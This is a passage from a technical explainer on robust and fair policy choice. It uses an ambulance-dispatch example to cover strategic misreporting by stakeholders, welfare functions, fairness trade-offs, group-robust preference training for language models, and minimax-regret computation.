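Under the third stakeholder's true weights, C is worth 60 and B only 53.08, so that stakeholder gains 6.92 points by lying. The first stakeholder loses 4.84 points and the second loses 3.16. The smaller exaggeration works just as well and looks much more plausible.

The lie succeeds because the honest result was close. When ε is below 0.25, B wins even if the third stakeholder reports (0, 0, 1), and when ε is above about 0.32, C wins without any lie. The other two stakeholders can retaliate by reporting (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which raises B to 60.27 so that it wins again, but then the service cannot learn from the reports what any of the three believes.

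The damage can be much greater than in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in one existing RLHF method, a single participant can reduce total welfare almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But they also prove that any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of participants (one third for three stakeholders).

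### Medians, caps and audits

The service could replace the average of the three scores with their median. The medians are 51.9 for A, 63.16 for B and 60 for C, so B wins. The third stakeholder's score for B is already the lowest, so lowering it further does not change the median. The disadvantage is that the median would also stay the same if B were catastrophic for the third stakeholder. The first stakeholder could still lower B's median to 53.08 by reporting a low score, although in this case C would then win, which is the policy this stakeholder likes least.

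Kleine Buening and colleagues instead take the median of participants' estimated weights for each feature, then choose a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Under their assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each participant supplies more data, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of participants and the amount of data both increase.

One of these assumptions is that a policy can set every feature independently. If the features were performance in our three environments, some policy would have to reach 90 percent of calls on a normal day, 70 percent in a storm and 60 percent in a power failure. Everyone would want that policy, so there would be nothing to negotiate.

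Without this assumption, using medians of weights can select a policy that most stakeholders rank last. The medians of our three reports are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 after rescaling. If the third stakeholder instead reports (0, 0, 1), the medians stay the same. With plain averages under these weights, A then beats B by 67.5 to 67, although two of the three stakeholders rank A last. The second stakeholder can benefit from falsely reporting (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), because all three medians then equal 0.1 and B wins by 64.7 to 60.

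A cap on reported weights is simpler. If no weight may exceed 0.85, the third stakeholder can't bring B below 60.03, and B wins. However, a stakeholder who truly cares only about power failures would also have to understate this, and the service would choose B even though the honest average favours C.

A lottery can remove the incentive to misreport. Ebadian and colleagues note that rules which draw an option with probability proportional to its points are strategyproof, meaning that a false ranking never helps. A voter who falsely moves an option up makes it more likely to be drawn and makes an option they like better less likely. The drawback is the 28 percent chance of ending up with A. Payments can also reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them impractical in many real settings.

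The service can also test its rule before using it by trying many false reports for each stakeholder and recording the largest gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the same test for rules that a computer learns from data, and warns that a weak search can underestimate the gain. In the ambulance example, if the search changes each of the third stakeholder's weights by no more than 0.05, B always wins and the rule looks safe. The search has to try larger changes to find the lie. With three weights, the service can check a fine grid of all possible reports, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of environments grows.

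Finally, the service can compare reports with data. The report (0, 0, 1), read as probabilities, means that every day brings a power failure, so a single normal day disproves it. The subtler lie is harder to catch, since it takes roughly 180 days of records to tell a frequency of 0.86 from one of 0.80, even if the days are independent. Such an audit also can't distinguish a liar from someone who is mistaken, although the service should correct the probability in either case. The service could instead take all probabilities from the records, so that stakeholders report only how much each environment matters to them. That leaves less to lie about, but no record can disprove a stakeholder's claim that a call during a power failure matters eight times as much as any other.

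## Protecting the worst-off stakeholder

Even when all stakeholders report honestly, the chosen policy can still be bad for some of them. If the ambulance service adopts policy A because it suits most residents, the first stakeholder scores the outcome at 81, while the third, who worries most about a power failure, scores it at 46. Whether the service should accept that gap is a question of fairness between people. It is easy to confuse this with the question of how cautious to be about environments, because maximising a minimum is a common answer to both.

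### The worst environment and the worst-off person

A policy can be robust without being fair, and the reverse is also possible. If policy A treats the coastal and inland districts alike, neither is worse off than the other, but crews reach only 40 percent of calls in a power failure. A hypothetical policy G reaches 90 percent of coastal calls and 30 percent of inland calls in every environment. Its overall figure is always 60 percent, so maximin over environments ranks it level with C, even though seven out of ten inland callers don't get an ambulance in time.

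If all the stakeholders share one performance measure, a policy's lowest stakeholder score is never below its worst environment figure, because each score is a weighted average of the environment figures. The two are equal for every policy if each environment has a stakeholder who puts all their weight on it, or if at least one stakeholder uses maximin. In the original example, the lowest stakeholder scores are 46, 54.4 and 60, and the worst environment figures are 40, 50 and 60, so C is best by either measure. If the third stakeholder's weights were (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the lowest stakeholder scores would be 57, 63.2 and 60. Protecting the worst-off stakeholder would then mean choosing B, while protecting against the worst environment would still mean choosing C.

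Whether the third stakeholder is worse off than the others depends on what the weight of 0.8 on a power failure means. If it is a forecast, this person is no worse off, because all three have the same ambulances and one of them simply expects more blackouts. Choosing C for that person's sake is then a precaution based on a forecast, which maintenance records may show to be wrong. If the weight expresses need, for example because someone at home depends on an electric ventilator, the low score means that the policy serves this person badly. From here on, we take the weights to express need.

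### Population shares and guaranteed minimums

Suppose the first stakeholder represents 70 percent of residents, the second 20 percent and the third 10 percent. The service can use these shares as weights, weight the three stakeholders equally, or maximise the lowest score. It can also use the population shares but require a score of at least 50 for each stakeholder.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
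|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 72.7 | 69.04 | 60 | A |
| Equal shares | 61.3 | 64.8 | 60 | B |
| Lowest score | 46 | 54.4 | 60 | C |
| Population shares, at least 50 for everyone | Fails | 69.04 | 60 | B |

With population shares, every resident has the same weight. If the second group stays twice as large as the third, A wins once the first group exceeds about 52 percent of residents, so a narrow majority gets its favourite. Equal shares give each point of view the same weight instead, so a resident in the third group counts seven times as much as one in the first. This happens to produce a compromise here, but it would do so for any small group, whether or not its members were badly off.

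Maximising the lowest score selects C, which lowers the first stakeholder's score by 21 points compared with A and raises the third's by 14. The step from B to C is the hardest to justify. The third group gains 5.6 points, or 0.56 when weighted by its population share, while the other two groups lose 11.2 and 8.8 points, or 9.6 in total when weighted the same way. Anyone who prefers C to B therefore has to believe that a point for someone in the third group is worth more than 17 points for other residents.

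The guaranteed minimum lowers the population score much less. Requiring a score of at least 50 rules out A and leaves B, which scores 3.66 points lower on the population measure. For the choice between A and B, this has the same effect as counting each member of the third group about 5.4 times. But raising the minimum slightly can lower the population score sharply. The service can still use B with a minimum of 54, but only C meets a minimum of 55, and it scores another 9 points lower. No policy can guarantee more than 60. The service should calculate these losses before it promises a minimum, because a round number may be just high enough to rule out a policy with a much better population score.

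### From the sum to the minimum

The power means are a family of compromises between the average and the lowest score. A power mean raises each stakeholder's score to the power p, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. The scores must be positive. This is the formula from the energy study in Bochum, with stakeholders' scores in place of one person's objectives and p in place of γ. With p = 1 it gives the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score, or egalitarian welfare. The lower p is, the more an extra point counts when it goes to someone with a low score.

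| p, with population shares | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 60 | A |
| 0 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 60 | A |
| −2 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 60 | B |
| −30 | 49.7 | 58.7 | 60 | C |

As p falls, the choice moves from A to B at about −1.85, and to C only at about −23. The third group makes up only 10 percent of the population, so even a strong concern for low scores doesn't give it much influence. With equal shares, B wins from p = 1 down to about −9.5, C wins below that, and A never wins. A planner who picks p still has to decide how much each group counts.

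Generalised Gini welfare sorts the stakeholders' scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. This is the earlier rank-weight rule, applied to stakeholders instead of environments. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 56.3 for A, 62.1 for B and 60 for C. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, B falls to 59.0 and C scores highest.

The weights determine how much loss the planner will accept to help the worst-off. If the lowest score has a weight of 0.5 and the highest has a weight of 0.2, taking a point from the best-off person is worthwhile when more than 0.4 points reach the worst-off, provided the order of the scores doesn't change. According to Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, the Gini axioms yield egalitarian welfare if we also require that such a transfer always be an improvement, however much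 of it is lost.

Who counts as worst-off also depends on the scale. *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2011) applies rank weights to each person's regret, the gap between the best score any policy could give that person and the score they get. In our example, these best scores are 81, 68.8 and 60.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Largest regret | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
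|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11.8 | 14 | 14 | 10.5 |
| B | 9.8 | 0 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| C | 21 | 8.8 | 0 | 21 | 13.1 |

On this scale, the first stakeholder is the one who needs protection from C, and both rules select B. As with environments, using regret limits avoidable losses, while using raw scores protects a level of care. Someone whose best possible score is 60 may need help more than someone who has dropped from 81 to 71.

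### Welfare functions as worst cases

The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that a just society is one that people would design without knowing their own place in it. Cousins turns this "veil of ignorance" into a game in which a planner designs a society and an opponent then decides which member the planner will become. An opponent who can choose anyone always picks the worst-off person, so the planner maximises the lowest score. Restricting the opponent's choice produces other welfare functions.

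| Weights the opponent may put on the groups | Welfare function |
|---|---|
| Any weights | Lowest score |
| One fixed set of weights | Weighted average |
| At least a share γ of each group's population weight | γ × weighted average + (1 − γ) × lowest score |
| A fixed list of weights, assigned to the groups in any order | Generalised Gini |

These are special cases of the rule with a set Λ of possible stakeholder weights. For example, if every group is guaranteed at least half its population weight, the scores are 59.4 for A, 61.7 for B and 60 for C, so B wins. A wins when γ is above about 0.70, and C wins when it is below about 0.38. The Gini weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 suit a planner who knows the groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the population but not which is which, and who prepares for the worst assignment.

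Power means between the two extremes don't fit in the table. If everyone's score rises by 10 points, any worst case over weights that add up to 1 also rises by 10. But when scores of 10 and 90 rise to 20 and 100, their geometric mean rises by 14.7, from 30 to 44.7. Cousins obtains the power means by transforming the scores before weighting them, for instance by taking logarithms when p = 0.

The service can therefore use the same mathematics for fairness as for robustness, but it needs a different justification for each. An ambiguity set over environments describes forecasts that may be true, whereas a set of group weights need not describe any uncertainty, because the service may know exactly how many people belong to each group. Cousins makes a similar point about the Gini family, which also follows from fairness axioms unrelated to robustness.

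### A short list of policies for the whole family

Few people know whether they want p to be −1 or −5. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, avoid having to choose p by computing a small portfolio of policies. For every p from 1 down to minus infinity, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach a fraction α of the highest possible welfare for that p. Decision makers can then compare how the policies affect each group and deploy one. With the prepared policies of Lutz and colleagues, the organisation instead waits to see which environment it is in before choosing.

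With N stakeholders, the algorithm starts at

$$p_0=-\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

At $p_0$, the power mean is so close to the lowest score that the best policy for $p_0$ is also good enough for every lower p. The algorithm adds that policy to the portfolio, searches for a higher p up to which the policy remains good enough, and adds the best policy for that p. It repeats the search from there until it reaches p = 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. This limit does not depend on the number of stakeholders.

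For the ambulance service with equal shares and α = 0.9, $p_0$ is about −10.4, and C is the best policy at that value. The algorithm stops after C because C's score of 60 is 93 percent of B's average of 64.8 at p = 1. B alone would also qualify, since its lowest score of 54.4 is 91 percent of C's. A list with both policies includes the best one for every p.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and has a limited number of health workers to phone them. Different reward functions gave priority to different social groups. One policy reached at least 92.4 percent of the best welfare at every p tested, and two reached 98.2 percent. When policies were trained for randomly chosen values of p, the corresponding averages were 71.6 and 94.1 percent. In a simulated disaster with twelve clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy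 reached 70.6 percent, two reached 90.4 percent and four reached 99.8 percent. The benchmark was the best of a set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so better policies could exist outside that set.

### Equality that helps nobody

Some fairness rules are meant to close the gap between groups instead of raising the lowest score. Suppose C is unavailable and a policy H would reach 50 percent of calls in every environment. All three stakeholders score H at 50, which is perfectly equal, but they score B at 71.2, 68.8 and 54.4, so choosing H over B would leave everyone worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Maximising the lowest score avoids it by selecting B, whose lowest score is 54.4. That rule can impose large losses on the better-off, as C does, but only when somebody at the bottom gains.

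Levelling down can be hard to notice when a fairness rule applies to decisions instead of their results. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) describe an algorithm that selects patients for treatment using only which of two equally large groups they belong to. Suppose 80 percent of group 1 needs treatment but only 20 percent of group 0 does. The equalised odds rule requires that patients who need treatment have the same chance of getting it in both groups, and likewise for patients who don't need it. Since group membership is the algorithm's only input, it has to treat both groups at the same rate.

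| Decision | Right decisions in group 1 | Right decisions in group 0 | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of group 1 and none of group 0 | 80% | 80% | No |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 20% | Yes |
| Treat a random half of each group | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Treat no one | 20% | 80% | Yes |

The first option serves both groups equally well, but equalised odds forbids it. Every permitted option is worse for at least one group and better for neither. Allowing a small difference in treatment rates doesn't resolve the conflict, because the best option treats everyone in one group and no one in the other. Liang and Lu also find that the more the planner dislikes inequality, the larger the planner's loss from the rule.

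Liang and Lu prove a more general result for four common parity rules. If the best decision isn't the same for every type of person, then for any of these rules and any measure of accuracy, there is some population for which a designer using them and a welfare planner choose differently. The two can still agree in many cases. For example, if both groups needed treatment equally often, treating everyone would satisfy both the designer and the planner. Liang and Lu conclude that parity rules may still be right but need a justification other than welfare behind a veil of ignorance. One candidate is the view that a hospital should never treat patients differently because of their group, even when doing so helps both groups.

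Equality can also require giving up far more than protecting the worst-off does. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) uses German credit data to compare a lender's profit with how applicants fare in different social groups. When the lender could set a separate approval threshold for each group, policies judged fair by how the worst-off group fared kept about 98 percent of the maximum profit, while removing all inequality between the groups reduced it to below 75 percent. Gupta and colleagues recommend showing stakeholders these trade-offs before anyone fixes a fairness rule. The ambulance service could likewise show stakeholders the trade-offs for its list of possible minimums before choosing one.

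### Fairness before and after the outcome

Suppose crews reach 50 percent of calls in both districts, and the service can afford one extra crew, which would add 10 percentage points in whichever district it serves. The service could send the crew to the coast or toss a coin to choose the district. By Harsanyi's theorem, a planner must add up expected scores and so be indifferent between the two options. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both districts a chance.

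| Decision | Lowest expected score | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Send the crew to the coast | 50 | 50 |
| Toss a coin | 55 | 50 |

The first column shows fairness before the outcome is known, and supports Diamond. The second shows it afterwards, when one district is at 60 and the other at 50 however the coin lands. Those who judge fairness afterwards can point out that having had a chance does nothing for the district that lost. A possible reply is that the crew has to go somewhere, and a fair chance is the only thing the service can still divide equally.

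Changes in the environment can act like a coin toss. If storms and power failures are equally likely, the district version of policy C is fair to both districts before a disruption happens, but unfair once either kind does.

Kim and colleagues' portfolios can use either the welfare of people's expected rewards or the expected welfare of their actual rewards. The first is usually more suitable when a policy runs many times and the rewards add up, and the second when a single run matters most. If a daily coin toss decided which district got the extra crew, the districts would have nearly equal shares within a year. But most patients call an ambulance only a few times in their lives, so a good average doesn't compensate someone who called on a day when the other district had the crew. Expected scores are therefore a better measure of fairness between districts than between patients.

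Randomising can also reduce how much a guarantee lowers the population measure. If the service uses A on 52 percent of days and B on the rest, the third stakeholder's expected score is just above 50. The population measure is then about 70.9, so the minimum lowers it by 1.8 points instead of 3.66. However, the third stakeholder still scores the service at 46 on days when it uses A, so randomising meets the guarantee only if the service promised an average.

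Gupta and colleagues found that under a standard of equality between groups, random lending policies did strictly better than fixed thresholds in their credit example, because they allowed less inequality for the same profit. This can happen when opposite gaps cancel out. If one policy favours the first group by 10 points and another favours the second by 10, choosing between them by coin toss leaves no gap in expected results. But whichever policy is chosen still has a 10-point gap, so equality in expected results may be little comfort to an applicant who lost a loan to the draw.

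### Language models for groups that disagree

Developers face the same choice when they train one language model on feedback from groups of different sizes. Fitting a single reward function to everyone's answers gives large groups the most influence. Two methods from 2024, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, train for the worst-off group instead. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes both as minimising the worst-case loss over a set of group weights, so both methods belong to the family in Cousins's table.

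A small group supplies little data, which makes it hard to learn what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning features that the groups have in common, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of each group's share. The method gave minorities higher average scores and win rates than MaxMin-RLHF in sentiment control, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, and its advantage was clearest when the minority was small. The paper also shows that finding the worst-off group can take a lot of data when the groups are close together. The extra data needed to maximise the lowest reward grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the gap between groups, so halving the gap requires about sixteen times as much extra data.

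Reweighting the groups doesn't help if behaviour changes within a group. Jian and Yang therefore take the worst case at three levels: the mix of groups, the prompts each group writes, and the preferences its members express. For the third level, they assume that up to a fraction ρ of the preference labels may be wrong. Training then doesn't reward the model for being more than 1 − ρ certain (95 percent if ρ is 0.05) about which answer people prefer.

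The table compares this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The figures are the percentage of preferences that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicted correctly. "Shifted" means the mix of groups changed after training. With group weights only, the method is the same as Group Robust Preference Optimization.

| Training method | Average | Worst group | Average, shifted | Worst group, shifted |
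|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Group weights only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| All three levels | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |

When the mix of groups stayed the same, reweighting lowered the average by nearly 2 points and didn't help the worst group. After the mix shifted, it slightly improved both the average and the worst group's result. On a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, reweighting raised the worst group's accuracy from 86.19 to 87.02 percent without a shift but left it almost unchanged with one, at 83.39 percent compared with 83.44 for DPO. The full method helped the worst group much more on the first model, and the average did not fall. But a computer formed the six groups by clustering similar texts, so we can learn little from the experiment about conflicts between people.

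Another way to reduce the conflict is to let users say what they want. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained one LLaMA-2-7B model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary kept shifting the mix of requests towards the preferences that the model served worst. It chose a spread of preferences instead of the single worst one, which can change abruptly as the model improves. In tests on the BeaverTails dataset, the model's worst result for any preference was better than that of every competing method. The model also covered the largest range of trade-offs on all three pairs of objectives tested, so there was no sign that the improvement came at the expense of other preferences. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for training a separate model for each of eleven preferences. Like the groupwise method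 of Brodkey and colleagues, this works only where a system can treat its users differently.

Fairness also matters earlier, when developers decide whose opinions to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, assume that a language model guesses most people's preferences and that the budget covers real answers for only 20 percent of the comparisons. Each person's utility is a measure of how accurately the resulting data represents them. The next question goes roughly to whoever has the highest value of

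$$\text{expected error removed}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $U_i$ is the person's current utility, $w_i$ is their fixed weight and ε is a small constant. Here ρ plays the part of p in the power means, so a lower ρ favours people whom the data represents badly. Raising $w_i$ favours a chosen group regardless of how well the data represents it.

The experiments used artificial personas and a randomly chosen target group of 10 percent. These are the results for the African personas, with utility as a percentage.

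| Setting | Average | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| Double weight for the target group, ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

The target group gained about 4 points, while the average fell by 0.14. The target group is a tenth of the personas, so the rest must have lost about 0.6 points each on average. The worst-represented personas also lost, although the lower ρ was meant to help them. Across the four main datasets, lowering ρ to −5 without favouring any group had raised their utility by 0.08 to 0.29 points, too little to make up for the questions that went to the target group. Giving a chosen group more weight can therefore harm the worst-off if they aren't in that group.

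Ding and colleagues also prove that if the minimum average utilities for separate groups can all be met at once, some set of group weights leads to a collection plan that meets them. The ambulance guarantee is similar, since it had the same effect as giving the third group more weight.

These choices had much less effect on the finished model. When Ding and colleagues trained models on the data from two regions under four different welfare settings, the average, worst-tenth and target-group results each varied by at most 0.13 points for the personas in the training data. Choosing more informative questions instead of random ones made a larger difference, of at least 0.37 points. A developer who gives a group priority in data collection should therefore check the trained model before telling that group it has benefited.

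## Computing the policy

With only three policies, the ambulance service can score each one and pick the best. A real dispatch problem has too many policies for that, and each policy's robust score requires a search for the worst distribution. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, describe an inner problem of finding the worst distribution for a given decision and an outer problem of finding the best decision. Solving the inner problem for every candidate can be slow, so many methods run the two searches together.

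### A game between a policy and an adversary

These methods treat the objective as a game with two players. One player chooses the policy. The other, the adversary, is a part of the program that sets the environment weights and raises them wherever the policy does badly. For minimax regret, the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_e q(e)\,R(\pi,e),\qquad R(\pi,e)=J^*(e)-J(\pi,e),$$

where π may be a random mixture of policies. In each round, the first player finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under the current weights, which is the best reply to them. The adversary then updates the weights:

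$$q_{t+1}(e)=\frac{q_t(e)\,\exp\big(\eta R(\pi_t,e)\big)}{\sum_{e'}q_t(e')\,\exp\big(\eta R(\pi_t,e')\big)}$$

The step size η controls how fast the weights move, and the division makes them add up to 1. This is the exponentiated-gradient update.

In the ambulance example, we start from equal weights. The expected regrets of A, B and C are 13.3, 8.7 and 13.3, so the best reply is B. With a step size of 0.1, the adversary multiplies the normal day's weight by exp(1.6) = 4.95, the storm's by 1 and the power failure's by exp(1) = 2.72. After rescaling, the weights are (0.571, 0.115, 0.313), and the best reply becomes A.

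| Round | Weights: normal day, storm, power failure | Best reply | Its regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | B | 16, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0.571, 0.115, 0.313 | A | 0, 20, 20 |
| 3 | 0.153, 0.228, 0.619 | C | 30, 10, 0 |
| 4 | 0.712, 0.144, 0.144 | A | 0, 20, 20 |

The choices never settle on one policy, so the useful output is the average over the rounds. In the first eight rounds, A is the best reply four times and B and C twice each. Drawing a policy at random in those proportions gives expected regrets of 11.5, 12.5 and 12.5. Under the average weights for the same rounds, about (0.40, 0.22, 0.38), no policy has an expected regret below 10.2. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore between 10.2 and 12.5. The service can stop when this gap is small enough.

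With more rounds and smaller steps, the averages approach a mixture that uses A with probability 9/19 and B and C with probability 5/19 each. Its expected regret is 230/19, or about 12.1, in every environment, while B alone has a largest regret of 16. The mixture reaches an average of 77.9 percent of calls on a normal day, 57.9 percent in a storm and 47.9 percent in a power failure. As with the earlier lotteries, the regret guarantee holds only on average.

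For a table this small, a linear program finds the exact answer by minimising a number t, subject to the mixture's expected regret being at most t in each environment. The game is more useful when nobody can list the policies, because the first player needs only a method for finding a good reply. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) uses the game to plan patrols against poachers whose behaviour is uncertain. Its algorithm, MIRROR, solves a smaller game with a limited set of patrol strategies and poacher behaviours, and uses reinforcement learning to find replies for both sides.

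Another method, from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), searches directly for the adversary's final weights by using each best reply to rule out others. B is the best reply to equal weights and has an expected regret of 8.7 under them, so the adversary can guarantee at least that much. Any weights that give B a lower regret, such as the second stakeholder's (4.2), therefore cannot be the adversary's best choice. With high probability, each best reply rules out at least a third of the remaining possibilities.

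### Models that cannot be listed

A neural network has too many possible settings for a program to find an exact best reply. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) replaces the best reply with a small improvement. Its method, group DRO, divides the training data into groups and seeks the model with the lowest loss on its worst group. At each step, the program draws an example from a random group, raises that group's weight according to the model's loss on the example, and adjusts the model in proportion to the new weight. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which made training unstable. Changing the weights gradually avoids this instability and adds less than 5 percent to the running time.

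Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error of the averaged model shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Convexity also removes the need for a lottery over models, because a single model with averaged parameters does at least as well in every group as the separate models do on average. Neither result covers neural networks in general, and the ambulance service can't average dispatch rules A and B into a single rule that performs halfway between them.

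Agnostic federated learning uses a similar game across devices. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, protect the model against any client mixture in a chosen set. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the true mixture as unknown, since it may differ from each client's share of the data.

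Mohri and colleagues show that more data does not solve this problem. Suppose one client's examples all have label 1, while the other's are split evenly between labels 0 and 1. If both clients supply the same amount of data, ordinary training produces a model that gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, while robust training produces one that gives it 1/2.

| Training | Loss, first client | Loss, second client |
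|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.288 | 0.837 |
| Robust | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The robust model lowers the worst loss by 0.144, which ordinary training could not match with any amount of extra data. But it more than doubles the first client's loss, so choosing it requires the same kind of justification as choosing C to protect the third stakeholder.

Mohri and colleagues update the weights by addition instead of multiplication. They add the step size times each client's loss to that client's weight, then move the weights to the nearest point in the permitted set. This projection also works when the ambiguity set excludes some distributions. For contamination, the service can instead fix the forecast's share of the weights and apply the exponentiated update only to the rest. If the stakeholders have separate performance measures, the program updates each stakeholder's environment weights separately.

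### The least favourable distribution

In the ambulance game, the adversary's average weights approach the least favourable distribution, which is 15/38 for a normal day, 1/38 for a storm and 22/38 for a power failure. Under these weights, A, B and C all have an expected regret of 12.1, so the service cannot lower its expected regret by changing the mixture. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such a balance exists for any finite list of environments with finitely many states, actions and time steps, as long as policies can be random.

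The service has in effect trained its policy on these weights, which may differ greatly from the weights the stakeholders reported. The last row below uses the average of the stakeholders' contamination scores with ε = 0.3, which earlier selected B. In that row, the adversary can move only 30 percent of the weight, and it puts all 30 percent on the power failure.

| Source of the weights | Normal day | Storm | Power failure |
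|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second stakeholder | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Third stakeholder | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of the three | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Minimax regret | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Average contamination score | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Under minimax regret, storms receive a weight of 0.03, although no stakeholder gave them less than 0.1 and one gave them 0.7. The service should publish this row next to the others. Otherwise the second stakeholder, who took part in a long negotiation about weights, cannot tell that storms had almost no weight in the computation.

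An environment's weight measures how much that environment limits the guarantee. If training helped crews under policy A reach one more percent of calls in a power failure, the largest regret would fall by about 0.27 points. The same improvement in a storm would lower it by only 0.01 points. The storm's low weight does not mean that crews do especially badly in a storm, since the mixture's regret is the same in all three environments.

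Publishing the weights can also lead to a better policy. Suppose the second stakeholder objects, and the service requires the adversary to give every environment a weight of at least 0.1, the lowest weight anyone reported. The least favourable weights become (0.42, 0.10, 0.48), and the best mixture uses B on 77 percent of days and A on the rest.

| Mixture | Regret, normal day | Regret, storm | Regret, power failure |
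|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum weight | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Minimum weight of 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 12.3 |

The largest regret rises by only 0.2 points, while the share of calls that crews reach in a storm rises by 7.5 percentage points. Most people would probably accept this trade-off, but nobody would have thought to ask for it without seeing the weights.

The least favourable distribution isn't always unique. Maximin on raw performance selects C, which scores 60 under any weights. Every distribution under which neither A nor B scores above 60 is therefore least favourable, including the third stakeholder's own weights. When there are several, the service should publish the range of these distributions, because a single row would make the result look more specific than it is.

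The weights are also not enough to reproduce the policy. A, B and C tie under the least favourable distribution, so someone who trained on it could end up with C alone, whose largest regret is 30. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that in their reinforcement-learning problems, too, a best reply to the worst weights need not be robust, and the robust solution may have to mix several.

Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which no weights lead to the robust model. We can build a similar case by adding a policy K with a regret of 12.5 in every environment. K would be the best single policy under minimax regret, since its maximum regret is 12.5 and B's is 16. But under any weights, at least one of A, B and C has an expected regret of 12.1 or less, so a search that minimises a weighted average would never select K. This cannot happen with convex losses and a convex set of models, because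 the robust model then always minimises expected loss under some distribution over the environments. For a neural network, the published weights show what the training emphasised, but the service still has to test the finished model in each environment.

### Why the search is hard

The time needed to find the best policy for a single known environment grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But Lutz and colleagues prove that finding one policy that minimizes the maximum regret across several environments is NP-hard. They consider policies that are deterministic, meaning each state always leads to the same action, and memoryless, meaning the action depends only on the current state.

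The proof uses 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle. The goal is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Lutz and colleagues turn each variable into a state and each condition into an environment. In every state, the policy chooses true or false, and an environment gives a reward if some choice meets its condition. Each environment is trivial on its own, because one right choice is enough. But the same choices must work in every environment, so a policy with zero regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that always found the best policy quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly too, and nobody knows how to do that. Drawing a memoryless policy at random doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a mixture has zero regret in every environment only if each policy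 in it does.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are manageable. KAPS, an algorithm by Lutz and colleagues, fixes or forbids one action at a time. At each stage, it solves every environment separately under the current restrictions, which gives a limit on how good any remaining policy can be. If that limit is no better than the best policy already found, KAPS discards all policies that satisfy those restrictions.

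The tests of KAPS covered 13 problems from six families, including disaster rescue, machine maintenance and a taxi simulation, with five minutes per problem on a laptop. KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, while the only other exact method tested did so on three. KAPS solved the taxi problem, which has 501 states, in 197 seconds but could not finish a frozen-lake puzzle with 64, so the number of states does not reliably predict difficulty.

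On the taxi problem, KAPS had a largest regret of 12.5, compared with 35.4 for a shortcut that averages the environments' transition probabilities and rewards, then finds the best policy for the average environment. The shortcut plans for an environment that doesn't exist. For example, if a storm blocks a road completely and a normal day leaves it open, the road in the average environment is half passable every day.

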